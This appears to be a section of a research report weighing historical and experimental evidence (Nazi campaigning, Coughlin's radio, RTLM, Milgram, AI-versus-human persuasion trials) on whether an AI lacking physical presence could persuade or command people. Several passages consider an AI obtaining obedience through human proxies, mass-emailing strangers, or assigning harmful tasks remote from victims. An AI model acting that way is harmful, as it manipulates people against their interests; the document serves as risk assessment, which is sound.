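Economists and political scientists have studied the influence of several twentieth-century leaders. They tested the effect of physical presence by comparing places a leader visited with similar places the leader never went to, and the effect of voice alone by comparing places that could receive the leader's broadcasts with places that could not. Most of them measured votes. Voting is secret and takes little effort, so their results are better evidence about attitude change and compliance than about the sacrifices a movement can demand.

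### Why visited places differ to begin with

A party sends its best speaker where there are many votes to win, or where the contest is close. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, found that Hitler's campaigning between 1927 and 1933 largely followed this pattern. He tended to speak in counties with many voters, in places he had visited before and, once he began flying to events in April 1932, near airfields. But the Nazis did worse in cities than in the countryside. A simple comparison of visited and unvisited counties would therefore make it look as if the speeches had lost the party votes.

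Selb and Munzert dealt with this in two steps. First they estimated each county's chance of a visit and matched each visited county with an unvisited one that had about the same chance. Then they compared how much each group's voting had changed since the previous election, a method called difference-in-differences. If one county always votes two points more Nazi than its partner, that gap exists before and after the visit, so it cancels out. They still had to assume that the two counties would have changed by the same amount if Hitler had visited neither.

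### Hitler's speeches and the Nazi vote

An effect of personal presence should be easy to find in Hitler's campaign. His party had little access to radio and its national newspaper sold poorly, so it campaigned mainly through speeches. Bavaria and many other German states banned him from speaking in public in 1925, and police reports then described falling attendance at party meetings. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Over the next six years he made 455 public appearances before a total audience of about 4.5 million, counting repeat attendees each time. The party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

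Selb and Munzert studied about 1,000 counties. They counted a county as visited if its centre lay within 10 kilometres of an event where Hitler spoke. Comparison counties had to be more than 20 kilometres away, because people just outside the 10-kilometre radius might have travelled to hear him. The study matched counties on factors including the size of the electorate, the previous Nazi vote, party membership and appearances by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker.

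Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero. Two elections in 1932 stand out, one for a positive effect and the other for a negative one. The figures below are derived from Selb and Munzert's matched samples and show the vote for Hitler or his party as a share of all eligible voters.

| Election | Counties | Previous vote | This vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential runoff, April 1932 | Not visited | 20.7% | 24.7% | +4.0 |
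| | Visited | 21.2% | 26.4% | +5.2 |
| Parliament, July 1932 | Not visited | 16.2% | 35.5% | +19.3 |
| | Visited | 15.0% | 32.0% | +17.0 |

In the runoff, Hitler's vote rose by 5.2 points where he spoke and by 4.0 points where he did not, so the estimated effect of a visit is 1.2 points, or roughly 500 votes in an average county of about 41,000 eligible voters. The sample was only 52 counties, and the margin of error puts the effect between about 0.2 and 2.2 points. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because President Hindenburg had cut the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself. Hitler flew to 21 events but still lost by far more votes than his speeches could have won him.

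For July, the same subtraction gives −2.3 points. The speeches are unlikely to have driven away that many voters, and the matching may have missed some other difference between the counties. The change in the unvisited counties is more informative. Their Nazi vote more than doubled in 22 months, although Hitler held no event within 20 kilometres of them in that time.

Selb and Munzert also found no systematic difference in effect between large and small events, or between one visit and several. Crowds ranged from 400 people in a gym to an estimated 100,000 at a sports field in Hamburg.

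The study's main weakness is that it shows where Hitler spoke but not who heard him. If newspapers or travellers spread the effect of a speech across the country, visited and unvisited counties would both have changed and the comparison would not detect it. Selb and Munzert think this probably mattered little, because most of the press was local and much of the public media was hostile to him. The estimates are also unstable when they cover only appearances shortly before an election. For March 1933, counting appearances in the last twelve weeks gives a gain of 2.1 points, the last four weeks 0.4 and the last two weeks 1.7, on samples of 30 to 56 counties.

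Local speakers, party branches and stormtroopers campaigned for the Nazis in the counties Hitler did not visit. In Hamburg, marches by Nazi supporters raised the party's vote on average, although some districts turned against it. The German evidence therefore suggests that the party did not need its leader to appear in person to win votes, but it leaves open whether it needed someone to.

Selb and Munzert note that, besides any effect on votes, the speeches may have raised money, attracted members or made the party look energetic. A speech that won no votes but turned twenty listeners into committed stormtroopers would have mattered a good deal for later violence, and this effect would not appear in the election returns. The available membership samples were too small to detect local recruitment right after a speech.

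### Atatürk's visits and children's names

The visits of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, are better evidence that presence matters. Assouad (2021), in *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building*, recorded his propaganda visits to more than a quarter of Turkish cities between 1923 and 1938. She measured their effect by how often parents gave children first names from "Pure Turkish", a new language the state was promoting to help build a single national identity. Parents who chose such a name were accepting a small part of that identity.

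Atatürk chose his destinations, as Hitler did, so Assouad also used districts that Atatürk visited only because they were on his way to somewhere else. These stops are closer to chance, since he had not picked the districts for their politics. The visits raised the use of Pure Turkish names by 7%, so if 100 children in a district would otherwise have received such names, about 107 did.

Atatürk's visits may have encouraged people to use the new names for reasons other than his personality. Local officials may have started to promote the names, and families may have thought it prudent to use them. Comparing his visits with those of İsmet İnönü, the prime minister and his second in command, partly separates these explanations, because İnönü also represented the state. In an earlier version of the research, Assouad (2020) found that Atatürk's visits had more effect than İnönü's. Atatürk's own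 standing therefore seems to have contributed to the effect, which fits Weber's view that a charismatic leader can win acceptance for a new political order.

In the same version, the effect came mostly from cities where Atatürk met local elites, not from those where he addressed crowds. This counts against the view that charisma works mainly by a speaker's physical effect on a mass audience. A few dozen notables, once persuaded, could pass the message on to everyone else for years. An AI could also contact local notables, but it would lack the standing Atatürk had as the founder of their country.

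Names are a useful measure because parents choose them for life and use them in public. But a fashionable name requires no sacrifice, and some parents will have picked one without caring about the politics. The study also doesn't show how much of the effect Atatürk could have had by letter or telephone.

### How hills isolate the effect of a voice

Radio carries the speaker's voice without the body. Its effects are hard to isolate because station locations, too, are chosen for a reason. Transmitters stand near cities, where people are richer, better informed and closer to other media, and any of these could explain a difference between places with good and bad reception.

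Hills offer a way around this problem. Suppose two counties lie 80 miles from the same transmitter, with similar incomes and voting histories, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. If the two counties then vote differently, the broadcasts are a plausible cause, because the ridge blocks the signal regardless of local politics.

To apply this to a whole country, researchers calculate each county's signal strength twice, once with the actual terrain and once as if nothing were in the way. The unobstructed strength depends on the transmitter's power and distance. They then compare counties where the unobstructed signal would be equally strong, so that the remaining differences in reception come from the terrain. Hills can also affect farming, wealth and roads, so the researchers adjust for geography and social conditions.

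Wang (2021), in *Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion*, applied the method to Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit whose radio programme drew 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s. Coughlin first supported President Franklin Roosevelt, then attacked him. Across 1,978 counties outside the South, Wang found that a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength lowered Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 57%. Excluding counties within 100 miles of a station hardly changed the effect, while including the South reduced it to 1.4 points.

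Coughlin's change of mind provides a further check. If counties with good reception had been hostile to Roosevelt for some other reason, they should have been so in 1932 too. Wang compared how counties' votes changed between the two elections and got a similar result. The stronger signal reduced Roosevelt's vote share by 2.3 points in counties with relatively few Catholics and by 3.9 points in the most Catholic quarter of counties.

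Researchers measure a message's effect on individuals by its persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour because of the message, out of those it reached who were not already going to do what it asks. A 1938 Gallup poll suggests that the stronger signal raised the share of regular Coughlin listeners by about 12 points. If these extra listeners account for all of the 2.4 points Roosevelt lost, about one in five of them abandoned him. Some would never have voted for him anyway, so the persuasion rate must be higher. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put it at about 28%, compared with 6% to 20% in typical studies of news media.

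The 1938 poll asked people to remember what they had listened to before the 1936 election, and the signal data used with it were state averages, so the arithmetic is rough. The estimated effect on votes does not depend on that poll.

Coughlin was much better at turning people against Roosevelt than at winning votes for his own candidate, William Lemke of the new Union Party, who averaged under 3% of the vote. In a county with an average share of Catholics, nearly all the votes that Roosevelt lost went to the Republican, Alf Landon, and Lemke's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. A stronger radio signal clearly helped Lemke only where there were many Catholics.

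Some of Coughlin's listeners may have gone further than voting. By the late 1930s his broadcasts were antisemitic and sympathetic to fascism. Places with better reception of his broadcasts were more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, and they bought fewer war bonds in the Second World War. Better reception in 1939 did not predict which cities had a branch of Friends of New Germany, an earlier pro-Nazi group, in 1934, so it is less likely that his stations merely happened to reach towns that already had such sympathies. Still, only about 6% of the cities in the study had a Bund branch in 1940, and founding one took local people willing to meet in person.

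### Radio with a state behind it

Radio in Germany first hurt the Nazis and then helped them, depending on who controlled it. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. Before 1933, when the Weimar government controlled political programmes, access to radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and his party took control of broadcasting, access to radio increased the Nazi vote.

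According to Wang's table of earlier studies, pro-government radio persuaded about 37% of the people it could have persuaded to vote against extremist parties in September 1930. The rate for Nazi radio in the March 1933 election was about 9%. The 1930 broadcasts were ordinary political programming with no speaker as famous as Hitler, so a charismatic speaker was not necessary for a large effect on votes.

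The main weakness is the timing of the second result. By March 1933 the Nazis also controlled the police, so people had reasons to vote for them besides the broadcasts. Comparing places with good and bad reception controls for pressure that was equal everywhere, but it can't show whether the broadcasts would have persuaded anyone if the speakers had not held that power. Adena and colleagues also found that later antisemitic radio propaganda worked best where antisemitism had a long history and backfired where it did not.

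The Rwandan radio station RTLM urged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that had good reception with villages where hills interfered with the signal. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted for their part in the violence, and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the total, to the broadcasts.

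Much of the station's effect was indirect. Militia violence rose in a village when neighbouring villages could hear the station, even if the village's own reception was poor. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that these spillovers caused more militia violence than direct exposure did. Listeners apparently recruited people who had not heard the station, so the broadcasts may have started some of the recruitment, but local people did much of it.

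Other researchers doubt that RTLM mattered so much. Scott Straus (2007) had already interviewed perpetrators and examined when and where people could hear the station. He rejected the view that it was a primary cause of the genocide and concluded that its influence depended on the violence under way around its listeners. Gordon Danning's *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018) disputed the later estimate and argued for using qualitative evidence alongside reception maps, which don't show who actually listened. Prosecutions are also an imperfect count of killers, since courts may have pursued cases more thoroughly in some villages than in others.

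Even if the 10% estimate is right, about nine in ten of the perpetrators would have taken part without the station. Its listeners also lived among soldiers, officials and militias who were organising the killing. RTLM is therefore evidence that a distant voice can add to mass violence, but poor evidence that a voice alone could produce it.

### Print

Print removes the leader's voice as well as their physical presence. Studies comparable to Wang's exist for newspapers but are harder to find for a leader's own writings, partly because there is no map of who received books and pamphlets, and hills don't block them as they do radio signals.

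Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2011) studied how the opening of a newspaper in a county that had none affected turnout in American presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2009) used a lottery to give households in Virginia a ten-week subscription to the *Washington Post*, then looked at voting for governor. Because of the lottery, they did not need hills or matched counties to isolate the newspaper's effect. The rates below, except for Coughlin's, come from Wang's table.

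| What people received | What changed | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| A canvasser at the door | Turnout in New Haven, 1998 | 15.6% |
| Coughlin's broadcasts | Votes against Roosevelt, 1936 | about 28% |
| Nazi radio propaganda | Nazi vote, March 1933 | 8.9% |
| Ronald Reagan's television show in the 1950s | Vote for Reagan, 1980 | 11.8% |
| A first local newspaper | Turnout, 1868–1928 | 12.8% |
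| Ten weeks of the *Washington Post* | Democratic vote, 2005 | 19.5% |

These rates do not rank the channels, because they cover different effects, such as getting supporters to the polls and changing their minds, and different periods, such as ten weeks of newspapers and a decade of television. But the rates for print fall within the range for radio and door-to-door visits, so print can affect voting about as much as other channels do.

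Neither newspaper study is about a leader. A newspaper is also a poor stand-in for an anonymous text, since it has a name, an editor and usually a local reputation, all of which helped readers of the *Washington Post* judge how far to trust it.

### What the broadcasts still had that a machine may lack

No study of these leaders compares one person's visits with the same person's broadcasts under equal conditions. The closest comparison comes from the German election of March 1933. Hitler's appearances before it gained him half a point in the main estimate, too small to distinguish from zero, while Nazi radio had a measurable effect. His case therefore provides no evidence that visits won votes that broadcasts could not. Atatürk's visits did have an effect, but without a measure of his broadcasts' effect, we cannot tell whether his presence was necessary.

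Coughlin's radio listeners did not need to see him in person to know his name, his voice and that he was a priest. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Charles E. Coughlin* describes his programmes as religious services with political overtones. The larger effect among Catholics is consistent with his priesthood earning him trust, although Catholics may also have listened more. The viewers who later voted for Reagan had likewise watched him on screen for years. An AI can speak aloud, but it has no parish or career that listeners can look up.

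The German and Rwandan stations had the backing of organised force, and a listener who acted on their broadcasts could expect approval, or at least safety. Coughlin had no such backing, but his listeners could discuss the same programme on the same day and join a political organisation he had founded, the National Union for Social Justice. An AI that talks to people one at a time does not, by default, give them a shared programme to discuss or an organisation to join, though it can answer their objections, which a radio speaker could not do.

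Among these cases, Coughlin's is the closest to an AI that persuades from a distance, because he used neither physical presence nor force. Wang found that his broadcasts led to lost votes for a president who won anyway, some branches of a small pro-Nazi group and lower sales of war bonds. In Rwanda, where listeners had armed organisers nearby, broadcasts may have contributed to tens of thousands of people joining in a genocide. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and Coughlin was not asking his audience to kill anyone. But a developer could reasonably cite the contrast as a sign that distant speech is far more dangerous where people nearby are ready to act on it. That argument depends on the setting in which an AI is used, so it gives no assurance about settings where such people already exist.

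## Experiments on asking, ordering and arguing face to face or at a distance

None of the historical studies compared the same appeal made in person and from a distance, but experiments have. They show that being in the room makes a large difference when someone asks a favour or gives an unpleasant order. The evidence on arguments is less direct, but it suggests a much smaller difference.

### Asking for a favour

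The most quoted figure on requests is that people are 34 times more likely to say yes in person than by email. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 university students each ask ten strangers to fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire for no pay. Some students carried questionnaires around campus, while the others used their own university accounts to email people listed in the university directory. Both groups followed nearly the same script, and the email explained that the sender was a fellow student.

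Students who asked in person got an average of 7.15 yeses from ten strangers, 34 times the average of 0.21 for those who asked by email. With 26 students asking in person and 19 by email, the averages work out at about 186 yeses from 260 people and 4 from 190. Because so few people agreed by email, a small change in their number would have changed the famous multiplier a lot. Two more yeses by email would have reduced it to about 23, and two fewer would have raised it to about 68. Roghanizad told Western News (2017) that he had expected a difference but not one that large.

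The email group was smaller because the university's ethics board worried that students were spamming one another and halted the experiment. Many recipients may also have seen the emails as spam. Unopened emails counted as refusals, and a yes by email counted only once the person had filled in the online questionnaire, whereas the students on campus kept their own tally of who agreed.

The gap was far smaller among people whose attention the researchers already had. In a second experiment, the researchers offered people $1 to complete a short questionnaire, then asked those who accepted to correct the grammar of a document for free. About 78% agreed in person and 35% by email, a ratio of 2.2. But only 44 of the 210 people who received the email completed the paid questionnaire, though all 210 had signed up in advance. The 35% is therefore about 15 of those 44 people, who may have been unusually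 helpful.

If presence multiplies agreement by 2.2 among people who are paying attention, the remaining factor of about 15 in the 34-fold gap would come from people who missed, ignored or distrusted the email. This split is rough because the two experiments used different favours. Distrust probably explains some of the 2.2-fold gap too. People rated their trust in the requester at 5.66 in person and 4.37 by email, while their discomfort at refusing differed much less, at 3.35 and 2.98. The ethics board also stopped the students from sending the second set of emails themselves, so a technician sent them all from a made-up university address.

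Someone who opens a chatbot has chosen to read its replies, so the ratio of 2.2 is a better guide than 34 to how much persuasive power a chatbot loses by having no body. An AI agent that emails strangers is closer to the first experiment, where the ratio was 34. It could make up for this by sending more emails. At that rate, about 340 emails would get as many yeses as ten requests in person, provided nobody blocked the sender.

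Roghanizad and Bohns later removed most of the distrust by having people ask their friends. Each participant asked five friends to proofread half a page of writing (Reynolds, 2022, *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*). Depending on the group, they asked in person, by video call, by audio call, or by recorded video or audio message. Asking in person worked best. A second study found that video and audio calls both worked better than email.

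Bohns gave the sizes of these effects to the magazine *Fast Company*, in remarks that beSpacific reprinted. Asking in person was 67% more effective than calling, and calling was 86% more effective than emailing. The researchers didn't compare asking in person with emailing directly, but if both ratios hold for the same favour, asking a friend in person is about three times as effective as emailing, which is close to the result for attentive strangers and far below 34 times.

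The two studies in *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021), with 490 people asking and 1,490 answering, found no clear advantage of video over audio. Giving a chatbot a voice might therefore recover some of the persuasiveness it loses by typing, while adding a generated face might recover little more. Most of the writers who think bodies matter would have expected the face to help.

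Reynolds notes that the results do not explain why asking in person works. It may be awkward to refuse someone who is standing there, or people may feel closer to a friend they can see. Bohns favours the first explanation, saying that people agree to things they would rather not do because they feel bad saying no in the moment. If Bohns is right, presence makes people comply without changing their attitudes. The friend hasn't come to think that proofreading is worthwhile, and might have refused given a minute alone.

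Studies of canvassing to raise turnout also concern requests, because the canvasser asks people to vote. Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2000) compared canvassing, telephone calls and direct mail in a field experiment, which Roghanizad and Bohns cite as evidence that face-to-face requests are far more effective than others. The experiment is weak evidence of how well canvassers change people's minds about a policy.

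### Giving an order

Proofreading half a page takes a friend a few minutes. What participants do in obedience experiments is closer to what harmful leaders have got people to do, because the participants believe that they are hurting someone.

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, paid 40 men from around New Haven $4.50 each to take part in what he called a study of memory at Yale University. Each man met an accountant who had been trained to pose as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", who was strapped to a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist.

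The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch that supposedly gave the learner an electric shock, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts and were labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but each teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315, and after that he made no sound and gave no more answers.

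A stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat ran the session. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." He ended the session only if the teacher still refused after the fourth. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. Psychology students who had read a description of the procedure expected about 1% to reach 450 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered, so they seem to have obeyed without coming to approve of what they were doing.

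Milgram then ran many variations, including one often described as orders by telephone. JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text, gives a full obedience rate of 23% for that version. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the original data sheets in Yale's archive and found that 9 of 40 men (22.5%) obeyed fully. The closest match for comparison is a version in which the learner could be heard crying out, where 25 of 40 obeyed fully, although the usual comparison is with the 65% from the 1963 version.

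Haslam and colleagues also describe the absent-experimenter version differently from the textbooks. In their account, the experimenter was called away, told the participant to carry on alone, and left a phone number. Either way, he had first met each participant at Yale and explained the study in person. The result therefore shows how people respond when an authority leaves the room, but it is weaker evidence about an authority they have never met.

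| What the experimenter did | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the room and gave orders | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Left, giving a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Left, with recorded instructions for the teacher | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Left, after another volunteer received authority to choose the shocks | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Left the shocks to the teacher, while another volunteer without authority suggested them | 4 of 20 (20%) |
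| Stayed in the room but let the teacher choose the shocks | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The other volunteer in the fourth and fifth rows was an actor. Each of those versions had only 20 men, so the figures are imprecise, but a deputy in the room seems to have restored most of the influence lost when the experimenter left. This gives limited support to the argument that an AI could gain the effect of physical presence by working through a human proxy, because the deputy stepped into a role that a scientist at a respected university had already established.

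As the last row shows, almost no teachers continued to the maximum shock when a man sat in the room without giving orders. More than a third did when a man left and gave his instructions by recording. Across 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, Haslam and colleagues found that 49% obeyed fully when someone explicitly ordered them to increase the shocks, compared with 12% when nobody did. The experimenter's presence made a smaller difference, with 46% obeying when he stayed and 33% when he left. An AI can give explicit orders as easily as a person can, although people may not accept them.

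Those percentages combine versions of the experiment that also differed in other ways. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers' estimate implies that the experimenter's absence cut the odds of full obedience by about two thirds. In the version where 62.5% obeyed, that would lower the figure to about 35%. A drop that large would matter much more to someone who needs most people to obey than to someone who needs only a few.

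Archival work has also weakened confidence in the original experiments. Many participants may have doubted that the shocks were real, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four phrases. If he argued longest with the men in the same room, some of the apparent effect of presence came from the extra arguing.

### A modern test with four room arrangements

Dolinski and Grzyb tested physical distance in a single experiment, randomly assigning 20 women and 20 men to each of four arrangements. In the first, the participant sat with the experimenter while the supposed learner sat behind a wall. In the second, all three shared a room, and in the third, each had a separate room. In the fourth, which Milgram never tried, the participant sat with the learner while the experimenter was next door.

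They used "obedience lite", a milder procedure that the psychologist Jerry Burger introduced in 2009. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) explains that the session ends at the tenth switch, 150 volts, which reduces the stress on participants. Full obedience is therefore less extreme here than it was in the 1960s experiments.

According to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), 69 of 80 people obeyed every instruction when the experimenter was in the room, and 59 of 80 did when he was not. That is a gap of 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error nearly as wide, so the true effect could be very small or about twice as large. (The article's counts for the learner's position add up to one fewer obedient person, which suggests a slip somewhere, but it would hardly change the result.)

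The gap is much smaller than the 40 points in the original experiments. This fits the prediction that presence matters more as the demand grows, since the tenth switch is easier to press than the thirtieth. But the experiments also took place about six decades apart in different countries, and so many people obeyed in every arrangement of the new one that the gap could not have been much larger.

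Distance from the learner had the opposite effect. With the learner in the same room as the participant, 57 of 80 people obeyed fully, compared with 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. In the older experiments, obedience also fell, from 25 of 40 with the learner next door to 16 with him in the room, and to 12 when the participant had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate. When the participant only read out the words and someone else pressed the switches, 37 of 40 continued to the end.

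An AI that gives orders from a screen lacks the advantage of standing over its accomplice. But many tasks it might assign, such as copying a file or transferring money, would also keep the accomplice far from anyone who gets hurt, which makes obeying easier. A developer who cites the AI's physical absence as protection has to consider the accomplice's distance from the victim as well.

### Refusing to someone's face

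Many participants may have continued because they dreaded a confrontation. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* describes this explanation, proposed by Nestar Russell and Künstler (2024). Milgram noticed that people feared seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off in front of the experimenter. When researchers sorted the versions of his experiment by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter, obedience averaged about 55% in versions that required one and 11% in those that did not.

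This resembles Bohns's explanation for favours, and it would be reassuring for people worried about AI, because a user can stop answering a chatbot without facing it, as Jackson pointed out with the example of the laptop. But the versions were sorted decades after the results came in, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Fear of causing a scene also can't be the whole explanation, because 24 of the 80 men whose experimenter had left the room still went to 450 volts.

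Other psychologists think participants obeyed because they identified with science and wanted to help it. If so, a distant speaker could have the same influence over people who share the speaker's cause. The 2025 paper argues against this view because participants were visibly torn, and because in a separate experiment they obeyed just as often when the researchers presented the study as a commercial marketing test. The paper supports Milgram's explanation instead, that people under an authority stop feeling fully responsible for what they do. That explanation requires an authority whom people accept, but it does not obviously require a body.

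A test of whether AI could obtain this kind of obedience would need an authority that participants had never met in person. None of the arrangements above provides one. However, telephone hoaxers have got people who never saw them to commit serious acts, and Science in Poland reports that participants also showed very high obedience when a robot gave the orders.

### Arguing through text, video and conversation

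An argument depends less on the immediate situation than a request or an order does. The listener doesn't have to agree out loud or do anything, so awkwardness matters less, and good evidence remains good in writing. Presence might still help a speaker seem sincere or notice that the listener has lost interest.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite two recent studies suggesting that a visible face and a sympathetic manner, two of the things a body supplies, contribute little to changing opinions. Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. Santoro and colleagues (2025) found that skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In both studies a screen separated the persuader from the audience, so neither measured the effect of being in the same room.

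The contests between AI and human experts are also evidence, because the humans included people whose skills depend on personal contact. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, British adults rated their agreement with one of ten policies before and after a typed conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the effects below are changes relative to that group.

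| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

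The researchers tried hard to find good persuaders. The tournament began with 1,154 members of the public, who held 9,475 conversations over four rounds, and only about the best tenth went on to face the AI. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour for taking part and had a week to study the topics.

The debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved by about one point, too little to distinguish from no improvement.

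The gap closed, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, only when the AI was limited to the debaters' own pace and message length.

To measure how much information each side supplied, the researchers counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, making more claims was associated with more persuasion. But the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI, although they appear to have made only about five such claims per conversation. Something besides the amount of information must have made them persuasive, even in typed conversations.

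Warmth does not seem to have been that strength. In most of their conversations, the human persuaders said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones and 6 points less persuasive than the AI's.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong. This is a problem for Mercier's view that listeners check what they hear. Listeners seem to have had little to check the claims against on matters such as British policy, where few people know the figures.

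### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested requests as well as arguments, because the canvassers and the AI asked people for money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers knew the cause well, because their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves.

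Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so it apparently did not need a body to seem kind or to raise small donations.

The sums were small. The firm's real donors had given an average of about £36 each, while a movement can demand everything its members own. The experiment also leaves open whether the AI would keep its lead if giving caused the donor financial hardship.

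### Months later

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions a second time, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on what they gave.

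The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, but a single conversation had little lasting effect. Leaders of movements rarely depend on one conversation; they preach every week or live alongside their followers. An AI that someone consults every day would have as many chances to renew its influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues say that repeated conversations still need testing.

### An expert in the room

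Typing slowed the human persuaders as well as removing their physical presence. The debaters produced roughly 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking, while people ordinarily speak at about 150. Speaking aloud would slow an AI, since its average reply would take about two minutes to say. Because the AI's lead came largely from speed, a spoken debate might be close even if the human took part by telephone.

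A rough calculation shows how much the missing comparison could matter for requests. Asking in person worked about 2.2 times as well as email with attentive strangers, and perhaps three times as well with friends. If working in person multiplied the canvassers' 6.6 pence by the same factors, they would raise between 15 and 20 pence, against the AI's 21.3. Those factors come from small favours at universities and among friends, and nobody knows whether they apply to donations. But being present appears to give about as large an advantage as the AI has over people who type, so an expert fundraiser on the doorstep might match or even beat an AI in a chat window.

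That possibility gives limited support to a developer's inability argument. A canvasser can talk to people at only one door at a time, while an AI can talk to many people at once. An AI that merely matched a canvasser would also have shown that it can obtain what a skilled human obtains.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and didn't ask them to guess. Some may have suspected a machine because 300 words arrived almost instantly, and people rated the AI as more humanlike when the researchers slowed it down. Still, the experiments show how persuasive an AI is when nobody has said what it is, whereas a user who opens a chatbot by name knows it is an AI.

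Every pair also began as strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust, and note that text messages between friends can be unusually effective. Participants also met their persuader alone, so they didn't have to explain a change of mind to a neighbour or resist while the rest of a crowd agreed.

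## Group rituals and the pull of agreement

Movements usually surround recruits with people who already agree. Recruits sing, march and pray with them, and sometimes live with them too. If that company is what binds people to a cause, an AI in a private chat lacks it, and better arguments and a generated voice would not replace it.

The People's Temple, an American religious group, is an extreme case. In November 1978 its leader, Jim Jones, and more than 900 followers died at their settlement in Guyana, where members lined up to drink cyanide. The sociologist Eileen Barker wrote in *Religious Movements* (1986) that the community had rehearsed this suicide ritual several times. But some members died of gunshots as they tried to escape, and nearly 300 of the dead were under 17. Because the case mixes ritual with force, we can't conclude from it that ritual alone would have been enough.

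### Collins's theory of interaction ritual

In *Sociology of Masks and Social Distancing* (2020), the sociologist Randall Collins sets out his theory of what gatherings do to people. A successful ritual has four ingredients:

1. **Co-presence:** people are close enough to see, hear and sense what the others are doing.
2. **Mutual focus:** they attend to the same thing, and each knows that the others are attending to it.
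3. **Shared mood:** they feel the same emotion, whether joy, fear or anger.
4. **Rhythmic entrainment:** their voices and bodies fall into the same rhythm.

These ingredients strengthen one another. At a rally, people see their neighbours watching the speaker and watch more closely themselves. They pick up each other's anger, and shouting makes them angrier because, according to Collins, moving the face and body intensifies an emotion. The stronger feeling makes them pay closer attention, and they start to chant in time with each other.

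If all this works, people leave with a sense of belonging and what Collins calls emotional energy, meaning confidence and a readiness to act. They also come to treat symbols, such as a flag or a book, as sacred, and to regard disrespect for them as the worst moral offence. The excitement soon passes, but *Emotional processes, collective behavior, and social movements* describes its effects as lasting, partly because the symbols sustain the feeling.

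Collins's theory concerns the physical presence of the participants, so the persuader doesn't have to be in the room. A congregation can hold a powerful ritual around a scripture whose author died centuries ago. Hitler likewise did not have to lead the marches that won votes for the Nazis in Hamburg. If Collins is right, an AI can't be a member of the crowd because it has no body, but a crowd could still gather around it if people were willing.

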